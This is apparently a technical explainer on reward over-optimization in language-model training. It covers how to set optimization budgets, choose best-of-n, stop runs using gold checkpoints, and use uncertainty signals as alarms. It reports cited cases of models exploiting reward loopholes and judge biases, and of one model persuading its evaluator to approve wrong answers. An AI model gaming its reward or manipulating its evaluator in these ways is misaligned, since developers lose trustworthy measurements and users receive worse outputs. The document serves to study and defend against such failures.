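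Aouad and colleagues conclude that the optimization budget K should be close to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization. With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000 comparisons, the data term log(1 + 2pM) is about 8.7 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to this term and raises the ceiling on the gain by 4%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measurement. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of responses labelled by this model. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each amount of data. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. For the middle and largest proxies,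 √(log M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Results were similar with a reweighting of responses that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, nearly as much as the square root, though the square root fit significantly better for the two larger ones. When realistic noise changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy.

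Setting a budget requires knowing where the peak occurs, but the experiments test only its height. The theory doesn't predict a decline after the peak either. Its proxy scores each response at its expected gold value given the data, so pressure beyond log(pM) is useless but harmless. The model also assumes that a comparison between two responses provides no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalize. Nobody can measure p directly, and each tenfold error in it changes the data term by about 2.3 nats. Even if p is known to be 0.01, the term in the construction is only 2.0 nats at M = 300,000, so the theory leaves a wide gap between what it shows to be achievable and what it rules out.

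Reinforcement learning makes the advice even harder to apply, because it uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. A cap of 8.7 nats might end a reinforcement learning run long before it has used the information in the data. The law also doesn't cover a judge that is just a prompted language model, since that judge has no M. The law is most reliable as a warning that more data will bring only a small gain.

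### Finding the best n from labelled outputs

For best-of-n, a developer can calculate the whole gold curve from one pool of replies that have both metric and gold scores. Let Q(u) be the average gold score of replies at percentile u of the metric. The expected gold score of the selected reply is the average of Q(u), weighted by the best-of-n density n·u^(n−1).

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this fact in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It converts the metric scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of the gold curve is zero:

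∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

Suppose the sycophancy judge ranks replies well except near the top, and Q(u) = 100u − 50u^50. The gold score rises until about the 94th percentile, then falls to 50 for the replies the judge ranks highest. The equation gives a best n of 11, which corresponds to only 1.5 nats of KL divergence and has an expected gold score of 83. The expected score is 49 for a single random reply and 66 at n = 100.

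Khalaf and colleagues first tried the method on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a metric that they had deliberately reversed for its highest-scoring replies. They compared plain best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n candidates but favours higher scores to an adjustable degree. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of replies, tuned soft best-of-n beat plain best-of-n by about 10% in expected gold score from roughly n = 50 onwards. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Where over-optimization occurred, they found a favourable setting with an ordinary search over possible values. For some of the small models, scores disagreed with the gold measurement throughout, and the best setting was no selection.

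HedgeTune returns a single estimate with no confidence limit, so a developer should still subtract a margin from it. Gui and colleagues add a check on held-out data. They tested 65 combinations of five benchmarks and 13 reward models, with 32 answers to each prompt. They used half the gold labels to decide whether to cap n, and at what value, then measured the effect on the other half. The rule imposed a cap only if the four top-ranked answers out of 32 were worse than average. Across all 65 combinations, it raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 percentage points over always using n = 32. In the six combinations with poor top answers, all involving code, the improvement was 9.2 points. Soft best-of-n did about as well.

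The best n can depend on details that seem unimportant. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues gave the reward model Tulu-3 8B the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in different formats. Correctness showed no clear fall up to n = 256 when the model was given both question and answer, but with the answer alone it peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The missing question doesn't fully explain the drop, because there was no clear fall when the researchers masked the question but kept its place in the conversation. They suspect the change in chat format. A certificate should therefore specify the judge's exact input template along with the budget.

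A labelled pool also can't justify a budget larger than the pool, because a one-in-a-thousand exploit like the one described earlier hardly matters at n = 32 but can dominate at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

### Limiting pressure without limiting computation

In best-of-n, the number of candidates, n, sets both how much the developer searches and how much they trust the metric. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as good replies become more likely to appear among the candidates. The other part grows with √n times the metric's typical error, as selection picks up more of that error. The best n depends on the size of the error and on how often the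 starting model produces good replies, and a developer may know neither, especially for an individual prompt.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies each reply's original probability by

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Here β is a regularization strength, unrelated to the β in the gold curve, and λ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the sycophancy judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and β is 2. The cut-off is then 80, and the highest-scoring reply becomes 10 times as likely as before. Drawing more candidates brings the result closer to this distribution but doesn't raise the factor of 10. Under best-of-1,000, the same reply would become 1,000 times as likely. The method therefore limits how much more likely any one reply can become, which is the kind of limit that a small average error requires.

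Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. With the weakest reward model, selecting the best of 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method barely changed it. With better reward models, many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best value of β for it but didn't tune n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that suitable pessimism beats best-of-n when rewards are normally distributed.

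A developer still has to choose β using gold labels, so β replaces n as the budget to be set. The choice is harder if there is more than one gold measurement. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested plain best-of-n and four strengths of soft best-of-n on robot policies with 75 candidate actions. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of metric error. A developer with several gold measurements can calculate a budget for each and adopt the smallest.

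## When should gold measurements during training trigger a stop?

A fixed budget stops every run at the same point, but two runs with identical settings can go wrong at different times. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with loopholes that let a model earn full reward without solving the problem. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit the loophole. For each of eight training recipes, they repeated the same run ten times. Using five of the runs to predict the median onset of the other five gave an average error of 24%. Even a perfect estimate of the median would be a poor stopping point, since half of the runs reach onset before it.

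A developer can instead take gold measurements during the real run and stop when they fall. This uses up gold labels on every run, but it bases the decision to stop on that run's own behavior.

### The stopping rule

The simplest version works as follows:

1. At each gold checkpoint, save the model and measure its gold performance.
2. If the score is lower than at the previous checkpoint, add 1 to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
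3. When the counter reaches k, stop the run and return to the saved model with the highest gold score.

With k = 2 and gold scores of 70, 76, 79, 77 and 74, the run stops at the fifth checkpoint and the developer keeps the model from the third.

A larger k prevents more false alarms but misses more real declines. If experts label 400 new replies from the sycophancy-trained chatbot at each checkpoint and find about 80% of them good, the standard error of each measurement is 2 percentage points. The table shows how often the next comparison, or both of the next two, would show a decline.

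| True change between checkpoints | One decline (k = 1) | Two in a row (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| rises 1 point | 36% | 6% |
| no change | 50% | 17% |
| falls 2 points | 76% | 54% |
| falls 4 points | 92% | 84% |

When true performance is flat, every ordering of the readings is equally likely, so the probability of k declines in a row is 1/(k+1)!, or about 4% for k = 3. That is the probability at one point in the run, and the risk of a false alarm grows with every further checkpoint. During a real decline, a single reading that is high by chance resets the counter.

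Labelling more replies reduces both kinds of error. A longer interval between readings also helps, because performance has more time to fall, but it delays the stop. Without noise, training stops roughly k intervals after the peak.

Checkpoints evenly spaced by step count are too sparse early in training, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer could instead take one each time the KL divergence doubles. On the reinforcement learning curve used earlier, the best saved model then keeps at least 98% of the peak gain, wherever the peak falls. But with k = 2, the run continues to about four times the peak KL divergence before it stops.

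### A test on simulated runs

The *EvalStop* simulation is the most detailed test of this rule, with k = 2 and a check after every 15% of the run. It simulates 200 fine-tuning jobs sharing 64 processors. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Of these, 60% over-optimized: their performance peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The other 40% kept improving. The rule used only the scores, not the labels showing which runs over-optimized.

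The table compares the rule with the fixed stopping point and with a rule that stopped a run when its training loss levelled off.

| Rule | Stopped runs that were over-optimizing (precision) | Over-optimizing runs that it stopped (recall) | Published false-positive rate | Healthy RLHF runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | about 2% |
| Fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 100% |
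| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | about 38% |

The last column recalculates the published rates with only healthy RLHF runs in the total. *EvalStop* describes its rates as shares of those runs, but it gives 64.5% for a rule that stops every RLHF run, which should be 100%. The 64.5% makes sense only if the total also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which that rule never stops. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the rules.

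The loss-plateau rule did badly because the simulated training loss levels off at about the same time in healthy and over-optimizing runs, so a plateau gives almost no information about which runs are failing.

Noise weakened the gold rule considerably. The next table shows its effect at different standard deviations of the measurement error. For comparison, the fall after the peak is between 0.10 and 0.30.

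| Noise | Over-optimizing runs stopped | Healthy RLHF runs stopped (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 4–5% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 11% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 22% |

The headline results fall between the first two rows, so they apply to fairly clean measurements. *EvalStop* treats noise of up to 0.05 as realistic. At 0.05, the rule misses one failing run in nine and stops one healthy run in nine. Changing the share of RLHF runs that over-optimize mattered less. At the default noise, precision was 89.1% when a fifth of them over-optimized and 99.4% when four fifths did.

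The value of k has to suit the interval between checks. At the default interval, k = 2 stopped 93 jobs and k = 3 stopped 57. k = 4 stopped at most two, because too few checkpoints remained after the peak to show four declines. Checking after every 30% of the run left too few checkpoints even for k = 2, and the rule saved only 0.7% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% at the default interval.

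*EvalStop* argues for frequent checks because checking after every 5% of training saved 24.1%. But with the simulator's settings, stopping every over-optimizing run exactly at its peak would save only about 20%, so some of the saving almost certainly came from stopping runs that were still improving. The sweep over intervals doesn't include false-positive rates.

These results all come from simulations. The simulated failures always peak and fall, which is the pattern the rule is designed to detect, and the healthy runs keep improving to the end. A real healthy run often levels off, and on a plateau each pair of comparisons has a one in six chance of triggering the rule. The simulated noise is also independent from one checkpoint to the next. The experiments show that the rule works on the pattern it was designed for, but the simulated error rates can't support a certificate. *EvalStop* lists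 a replay on real training logs as the main missing validation.

### Declines in real training runs

Some real declines end before a schedule like this would take its first measurement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476. A first check at 15% of the run would have come at step 71. The sample is small, and the fall is only about two standard errors, but accuracy dropped at each measurement while the reward rose. The KL divergence grew nearly eightfold while the number of steps tripled, which is close to growth with the square of the number of steps, the pattern that favours early checkpoints.

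Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly such failures spread. They gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and tracked a second score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of these six runs, use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. A developer who measured every 100 steps with k = 2 would usually stop long after the shortcut had spread. Shortcuts that often accompanied good answers early in training took hold sooner, so a metric with such flaws needs its first checkpoints early.

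Other failures appear late in training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers improved for a while on science questions and collapsed after 500 steps. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that performance under this kind of reward rose and then fell in every configuration tested. Good results over the first few hundred steps are therefore no reason to stop measuring.

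The gold measurement can also fall while the metric stays flat. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training a search agent, the training reward gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. The reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A rule that triggers a stop only when the metric and the gold measurement move in opposite directions would have missed this decline, so the trigger should depend on the gold measurement alone.

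The speed of the decline also matters. In the rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues, gold performance after the peak fell by about 1.1 points per 20-step interval on the 8-billion-parameter science run, but by only about 0.2 on the medical run. When they resumed runs from saved models, the gold scores before and after differed by up to 0.7 points, which gives some idea of the noise. If each reading has a standard error of half a point, two comparisons on the science run would both show a decline nearly 90% of the time. On the medical run, both would show a decline only about 30% of the time, not much more often than on a flat run.

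Comparing recent readings with the best earlier ones works better for slow declines. The developer could average the last three readings and stop training when that average falls 2 points below the highest earlier average. Random dips would rarely trigger this rule, but on the medical run it would not stop training until nearly 200 steps after the peak.

Other sources give thresholds of this kind, although neither tests one as a stopping rule on gold measurements:

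- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping when the reward model's score rises but the win rate against the starting model stalls for more than 200 steps. This can respond before any decline, at the price of stopping healthy runs on a temporary plateau.
- *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dates a collapse from the point where the reward stays below 80% of its peak for five steps in a row, after first reaching 98% of that peak. The definition uses the training reward. Applied to gold scores, it would have caught the science run's decline but missed the medical one, which never lost a fifth of its peak score.

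A developer can use the stress test to choose among these rules. Its gold curve shows how early the decline can start and how fast it is. The developer can add realistic noise to the recorded scores, apply each rule to them, and count the missed failures and false alarms. The scores should include some from runs that did not over-optimize, since only those can reveal false alarms.

### Comparing whole distributions

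All the rules so far track an average, which can hide a change in the spread of scores. Suppose every reply at one checkpoint has a gold score close to 80. At the next checkpoint, 90% of replies score 88 and 10% score 8. The average is still about 80, but one reply in ten is now terrible.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared whole distributions. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of 6,000 training steps, using small reward models as the metric and a 7-billion-parameter one as the gold measurement. They evaluated the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps.

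They first rescaled the metric and gold scores to a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so that differences in scale wouldn't count. Then they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = average k(m, m′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(m, g)

Here m and m′ are metric scores for two different replies, and g and g′ are gold scores. The function k measures how similar two scores are, from 1 when they are identical towards zero as they move apart. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. If one distribution has a long tail that the other lacks, the result is positive even though the rescaled averages are equal.

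In each round, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. The average scores of the metric and the gold measurement moved closer together from round to round, but the late rise persisted. Wolf and colleagues therefore found a mismatch that the averages alone did not show.

A low MMD is weak evidence that the metric is sound, because MMD ignores which reply received which score. If a judge swapped the scores of the best and worst replies, the list of scores would be the same and the MMD would be zero. A rising MMD is a useful warning, but a developer still has to check whether the metric and the gold measurement agree on individual replies.

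Wolf and colleagues used these measurements to study over-optimization, not to stop runs, and they set no threshold for an acceptable discrepancy. The labelling took about 18 hours of computing for each configuration and random seed, compared with about 35 for the training pipeline. Human experts could not label 2,000 replies at each of 20 checkpoints on every run. For the sycophancy judge, a more practical approach would be to count the replies in each failure class and stop when any serious class exceeds a preset limit.

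### What an earlier checkpoint can't undo

Any rule that stops training after a decline in the gold score lets training continue past the peak. The savings in *EvalStop* imply that its stopped runs ended about 83% of the way through on average, while their peaks came at about 65%. If nobody is using the model yet and the developer has saved a version near the peak, this delay mostly wastes computing time. So does a decline that never triggers the rule, provided that at the end of every run the developer keeps the version with the best gold score. The highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that version is. But if users are already talking to the model during training, they are exposed to its behaviour until the run stops.

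Returning to a saved model is much safer than trying to correct over-optimization with more training. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's over-optimized policy, with a newly trained reward model, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy's weights before and after training worked better on average, but did not recover the most strongly over-optimized runs. Restarting every round from the original model was the most reliable.

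Returning to an earlier model does not fix the flaw in the metric. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions, and eventually persuaded the evaluator to approve wrong ones. Stopping early based on validation accuracy can avoid this collapse, but further training against the same evaluator could lead back to it. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Those answers then become part of the training signal, so the developer can no longer use them as an independent gold measurement.

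*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to go back to the last clean checkpoint, double the KL penalty and add the discovered exploit to the reward model's negative examples. This is a sensible repair, but the retrained reward model is a new metric. A certificate for the old one doesn't cover it, so the developer needs to run a new stress test before training resumes.

Returning to the best checkpoint also keeps any failure that became more common as successes increased. In the robot experiments, for example, the checkpoint with the most successes could be among those with the most wrong-drawer failures. The developer should therefore first exclude checkpoints where any failure class exceeds its limit, then choose the remaining one with the highest average.

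Some of a failing model's effects are outside its weights, so restoring a saved checkpoint doesn't reverse them. Other models may already have learned from its outputs, and an agent that trains on real systems may have deleted files or sent messages. Waiting for k declines in gold performance before stopping such an agent may give it time to do this kind of harm.

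## Can uncertainty signals replace a fixed budget?

Gold checkpoints use expert labels on every run, and they reveal a decline only after it has begun. An uncertainty signal needs no new labels, because the developer computes it from the metric or the model during training. It is meant to change as soon as the model starts producing outputs that the metric can't judge reliably. If a signal did this consistently, it could replace the fixed optimization budget, and each run could continue until its signal changed. So far, researchers have mostly used such signals to adjust the reward, and there is little evidence on how well they work as alarms.

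### Disagreement among reward models

Reward models that learn the same preferences should give similar scores to familiar outputs, but they may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. Only the random seed differed, which set the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. They then tried two cautious rewards. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

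reward = mean − λ × variance

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose five versions of the sycophancy judge score one reply 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, and another 95, 94, 93, 60 and 58. Both replies average 80. With λ = 0.1, the first reply's reward is 79.8 and the second's is 50.5. Their worst-case rewards are 78 and 58.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, or about 8.4 nats, neither cautious reward led to over-optimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the five scores did lead to over-optimization with that many wrong labels. Under reinforcement learning, both cautious rewards reduced over-optimization but prevented it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the gain.

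A newer comparison by Ono and colleagues is less favourable. They trained four summarization models with uncertainty-weighted optimization, using an ensemble of three reward models. All four did worse against human-written summaries than models trained on a single reward model with no such protection. The smallest won 6.1% of comparisons, down from 15.7% before training. On general instructions, the ensemble did better than the single reward model in both tests. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, but larger members didn't help the smallest summarization model.

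The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can all be wrong in the same way. According to Ono and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues observed in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that a model can still exploit a misleading feature if every member rewards it. Each member's error has a part common to all members and a private part, and disagreement measures only the private parts. If the standard deviation is 10 points for the common error and 4 for the private errors, the five scores for a reply typically spread by about 3.6 points, but their average is typically wrong by about 10, and would be even with a hundred members. Penalizing disagreement could even direct training towards the common errors, since exploiting them carries no penalty.

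Ensemble members that differ only in their seed probably share most of their errors. Using different training data or different underlying language models should make them more independent, though this has drawbacks. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse. If the preference labels contain a systematic error, even varied members may all learn it.

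Coste and colleagues used disagreement as part of the reward but did not test when it rises relative to the gold peak. A developer using disagreement as an alarm could average it over a batch of replies and compare the result with its level before training. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only differences between scores, so two members can rank all replies identically while one scores everything 10 points higher. The developer should therefore subtract each member's average score on the starting model's replies before measuring disagreement.

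### Outliers in a reward model's internal representation

Before a reward model calculates a score, it turns the reply into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. Replies that exploit the reward model might have unusual representations. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made such replies easier to spot by training a reward model to discard any information it doesn't need to predict people's preferences. The best version kept only 128 numbers for each reply.

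They then calculated a cluster separation index:

1. Group the trained model's replies into clusters with similar representations.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and measure its distance to the nearest reply from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of replies in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 100 replies form one cluster at a distance of 0.2, the index is 20. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 78.

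In a run against an ordinary reward model, with InfoRM used only as a monitor, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Across 16 sets of prompts, outliers appeared when the index jumped. Most of the replies that GPT-4 judged over-optimized were among these outliers. The representations of an ordinary reward model didn't work as well, because their outliers were often normal replies. A developer who wants this signal therefore has to train a special reward model for it.

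*InfoRM* also proposes stopping training when the index changes by more than 10 times the average of its earlier changes, but gives no results for this rule. The rule suits a sudden jump but responds slowly to a gradual rise. If the change doubled at every check, the rule would not stop training until the eleventh change, which would be 1,024 times the first. The rule is also too sensitive early in a run. If the readings are only random noise around a constant level, there is a 5.5% chance that the second change is more than 10 times the first.

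The index can also miss isolated outliers. The clustering method puts all replies that fit no cluster into one leftover group, which the published pseudocode treats as a cluster. If those replies lie in opposite directions, the centre of the group can fall among ordinary replies.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, avoided this problem by testing each reply separately. They calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's representations. For a reply with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

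D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers. If the representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the distance that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The signal is the share of the trained model's replies beyond that distance. That share should be about 1% before training, but Miao and colleagues dropped extreme replies when they fitted the distribution, so it may start higher. A developer should measure the starting share on fresh replies from the starting model.

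In four language models, the outlier share stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Miao and colleagues then used the outlier share to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before training, on two sets of prompts. The model stopped by this rule had a higher win rate than both a model trained to the end and a model trained with a KL penalty. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because they don't state the threshold or the rate of false alarms, and they had no gold score to show how close to the gold peak the rule stopped training.

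An outlier signal also can't detect growth in a failure that the starting model already produces often. In the drawer experiment, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before training, so an increase to 25% would add more of a familiar behaviour and might produce no outliers. In the sycophancy example, a chatbot that already wrongly contradicts 5% of users could start doing so far more often without triggering the alarm. The evidence from GPT-4's labels doesn't test such cases, because GPT-4 was told to look for repetitive, overcautious or irrelevant replies.

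### Hidden states of the model in training

Other information comes from hidden states, the numbers that the model in training computes internally as it processes text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that two replies' hidden states in the deeper layers were more similar when the replies had the same preference label. The paper's method, R2M, feeds the final layer's hidden states into the reward model and updates a small part of that model at every training step.

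R2M raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5 to 8 percentage points over the same training algorithm with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72% to 77% in one experiment and to 79% in another. But R2M produces no measure of uncertainty that could be used to decide when to stop training, and its main experiments don't locate a gold peak.

It also makes certification harder, because the metric keeps changing and the developer would need to stress-test the whole procedure. The updates don't use new human judgments either. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring reply as preferred and the lowest-scoring reply as rejected. If an exploit scores highest, the update trains the reward model to favour it even more.

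### How easily an update could change direction

SignCert-PO, the method by Ono and colleagues described briefly above, measures how much the reward model would have to change to reverse an update. During training, the model writes several replies to each prompt. A reply becomes more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Let A be the difference from the average, h the reply's representation in the reward model and h̄ the group's average representation. The final layer is linear, with weights w, so A = w · (h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length δ can therefore change A by at most δ × ‖h − h̄‖, and the smallest change that reverses the update has length

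Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each reply's contribution to training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error in w that the method guards against. Suppose two replies score 5 points above average, but one is 10 away from the average representation and the other is 2 away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 2.5. With ε = 1, the first gets a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely despite its high score, while the second keeps 60% of its usual weight.

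In a summarization experiment, the gold reward of a model trained without SignCert-PO peaked near a KL divergence of 100 and then fell. Even that peak was lower than the gold reward with SignCert-PO at the end of training. Using the signal to correct updates therefore worked better than stopping at the ideal moment would have. However, Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method by gold win rate. The gold reward also collapsed under SignCert-PO when the KL penalty was very small, so the method still needs a limit on how far the model can move.

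As published, SignCert-PO can't also serve as an alarm. It adjusts ε in each batch so that Δ falls below ε for a fixed share of replies, 40% in one experiment. That share is the same in healthy and failing runs. An alarm would need a fixed ε, which Ono and colleagues didn't test.

A large Δ also doesn't prove that the update is correct. At the start of training, the update direction was more likely to agree with the gold measurement for replies with a larger Δ. For later checkpoints, Ono and colleagues report that Δ still predicted whether the direction would stay the same under random changes to the reward model. That tests stability, and a stable reward model can still be wrong, just as an ensemble can agree on a bad reply.

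The table summarizes how researchers have used each signal.

| Signal | Main use | Test as a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Penalty in the reward | None |
| Cluster separation index | Monitor | Rule proposed without results |
| Outlier share | Monitor | One language model, two sets of prompts |
| Hidden states in R2M | Input to the reward model | None |
| Δ in SignCert-PO | Weight on each update | None |

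These experiments don't show how long before or after the gold peak any of the signals moves. The cluster index jumped at a known step, but Miao and colleagues had no gold curve for that run to compare it with.

### Live signals compared with a fixed budget

| | Fixed budget | Live signal |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The real run's gold peak is no earlier than the budget | The signal changes before gold performance falls |
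| Cost during a run | Recording the KL divergence | Extra reward models or extra scoring in most cases |
| Healthy runs | Stops every run that reaches the budget | Stops only runs with a false alarm |
| Run unlike the stress tests | Doesn't respond | May respond if the failure affects the signal |
| Suppression by training | Unlikely with an uncapped KL estimate | Possible if the signal influences training |

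Live signals vary widely in how much computation they need. An ensemble of five needs five scores for every reply. The cluster index requires replies to a separate set of test prompts, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it detects problems with some delay. Calculating Δ adds almost no computation, because the reward model has already produced the representations. In one test, each training step took about 7.5 seconds with or without it.

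A live uncertainty signal has an advantage on healthy runs, because the fixed stopping point in *EvalStop* ended every healthy reinforcement learning run in the simulation. But these signals mostly respond to unfamiliar outputs, which successful training also produces. If the starting chatbot rarely corrects its users, polite and accurate corrections may look like outliers, so false alarms would be most likely in the runs that improve most.

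The best argument for a live signal is that it may respond when a run differs from the stress tests. Suppose the budget is 10 nats, but the developer changes the training prompts and the chatbot finds an exploit at 4 nats. The budget allows 6 more nats of training on the exploit. A signal could prompt the developer to stop much sooner, unless the exploit is one of the failures it misses.

Training can also suppress the signal without removing the failure. Miao and colleagues subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward as a penalty, and the outlier share stayed low throughout training. Since the share depends on the same distance, this alone doesn't show that the model stopped exploiting the reward model. They have some separate evidence that the penalty helped. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of Llama2-7B trained with the penalty in 39% of comparisons and those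 of the version trained without it in 16%.

A developer can also weaken the signal without putting it into the reward. Miao and colleagues used the outlier share to choose their training settings, which mildly optimizes against it. With R2M, hidden states affect the reward, so training could favour hidden states that raise the score. A developer should therefore choose an alarm signal that affects neither the reward nor the choice of settings. For example, if training already penalizes ensemble disagreement, the alarm could use outliers in a separate reward model.

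A developer shouldn't replace the fixed budget with an uncertainty signal until someone has measured how reliably the signal precedes the gold peak. The signal may still be useful alongside the budget.

### Stopping at the budget or the alarm

A combined rule ends training when the KL divergence reaches the budget or the uncertainty signal passes its threshold, whichever comes first. The signal can only shorten a run, so adding even a poor one doesn't make the budget less safe, unless gold performance falls first and recovers later. A developer shouldn't enlarge the budget because of the signal, since the larger budget's safety would then depend on it.

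Suppose 5% of real runs would pass their gold peak before reaching the budget, and the alarm stops 60% of those in time. Then only 2% of runs pass the peak. Suppose the alarm also stops 5% of healthy runs halfway to the budget. In the earlier example, with a gold peak at 20 nats and a budget of 10, a run stopped at 5 nats keeps 85% of the best possible gain, compared with 95% at the budget. Averaged across all healthy runs, these early stops lose only half a percent of the best possible gain.

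The developer can avoid even that loss if the alarm pauses the run for a gold checkpoint. If the experts find a decline, the developer returns to an earlier saved model. If they find none, training can continue up to the original budget. The signal will already be above its threshold and can't give another warning, so the developer should schedule regular gold checkpoints for the rest of the run. A run with no alarm still needs a gold measurement at the end, because the signal may have missed a failure.

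### Setting the alarm threshold

The stress tests can supply the threshold if the developer records the signal along with the gold measurement:

1. In each stress test, calculate the signal at the KL values where real runs will check it.
2. For each run that was still healthy at the budget, note the signal's highest reading up to that point.
3. Set the threshold at the highest of these readings.

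If a new healthy run behaves like the m healthy stress tests, its highest reading is equally likely to have any rank among the highest readings of the m + 1 runs. The chance that it exceeds all the others and causes a false alarm is therefore 1/(m + 1), or 10% with nine stress tests and 5% with 19. This is the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however many checks it includes, because only the highest reading from each run is compared.

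For the sycophancy judge, suppose the highest outlier share in each of nine healthy tests ranges from 1.4% to 3.1%, so the threshold is 3.1%. If a false alarm uses up only one gold checkpoint, the developer might set the threshold at the third-highest of the nine values instead. This raises the chance of a false alarm to 30% but may catch failures sooner.

Real runs must use as many replies per check as the stress tests did, because smaller samples produce extreme readings more often. If the true outlier share stays at 1%, a run with 20 checks of 200 replies each has a 28% chance of at least one reading of 3% or more. With 1,000 replies per check, such a reading is very unlikely.

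The part of each stress test beyond the gold peak shows whether the uncertainty signal would have crossed its threshold in time. If gold performance peaks at 20 nats and the signal crosses at 15, the warning is useful. On the reinforcement learning curve, if the signal crossed at 40 nats, stopping then would be late but would lose only 8% of the peak gain, while stopping at 80 would lose 39%.

These results cover only a failure that the budget already prevents. The alarm is meant to catch runs that fail before they reach the budget, so the developer should test it on runs made to fail early. The developer could cause these failures by raising the learning rate, changing the prompts or giving the judge a known flaw, such as a bonus for self-praise. If the alarm misses most of them, the developer should leave it out, because it adds false stops for little benefit.

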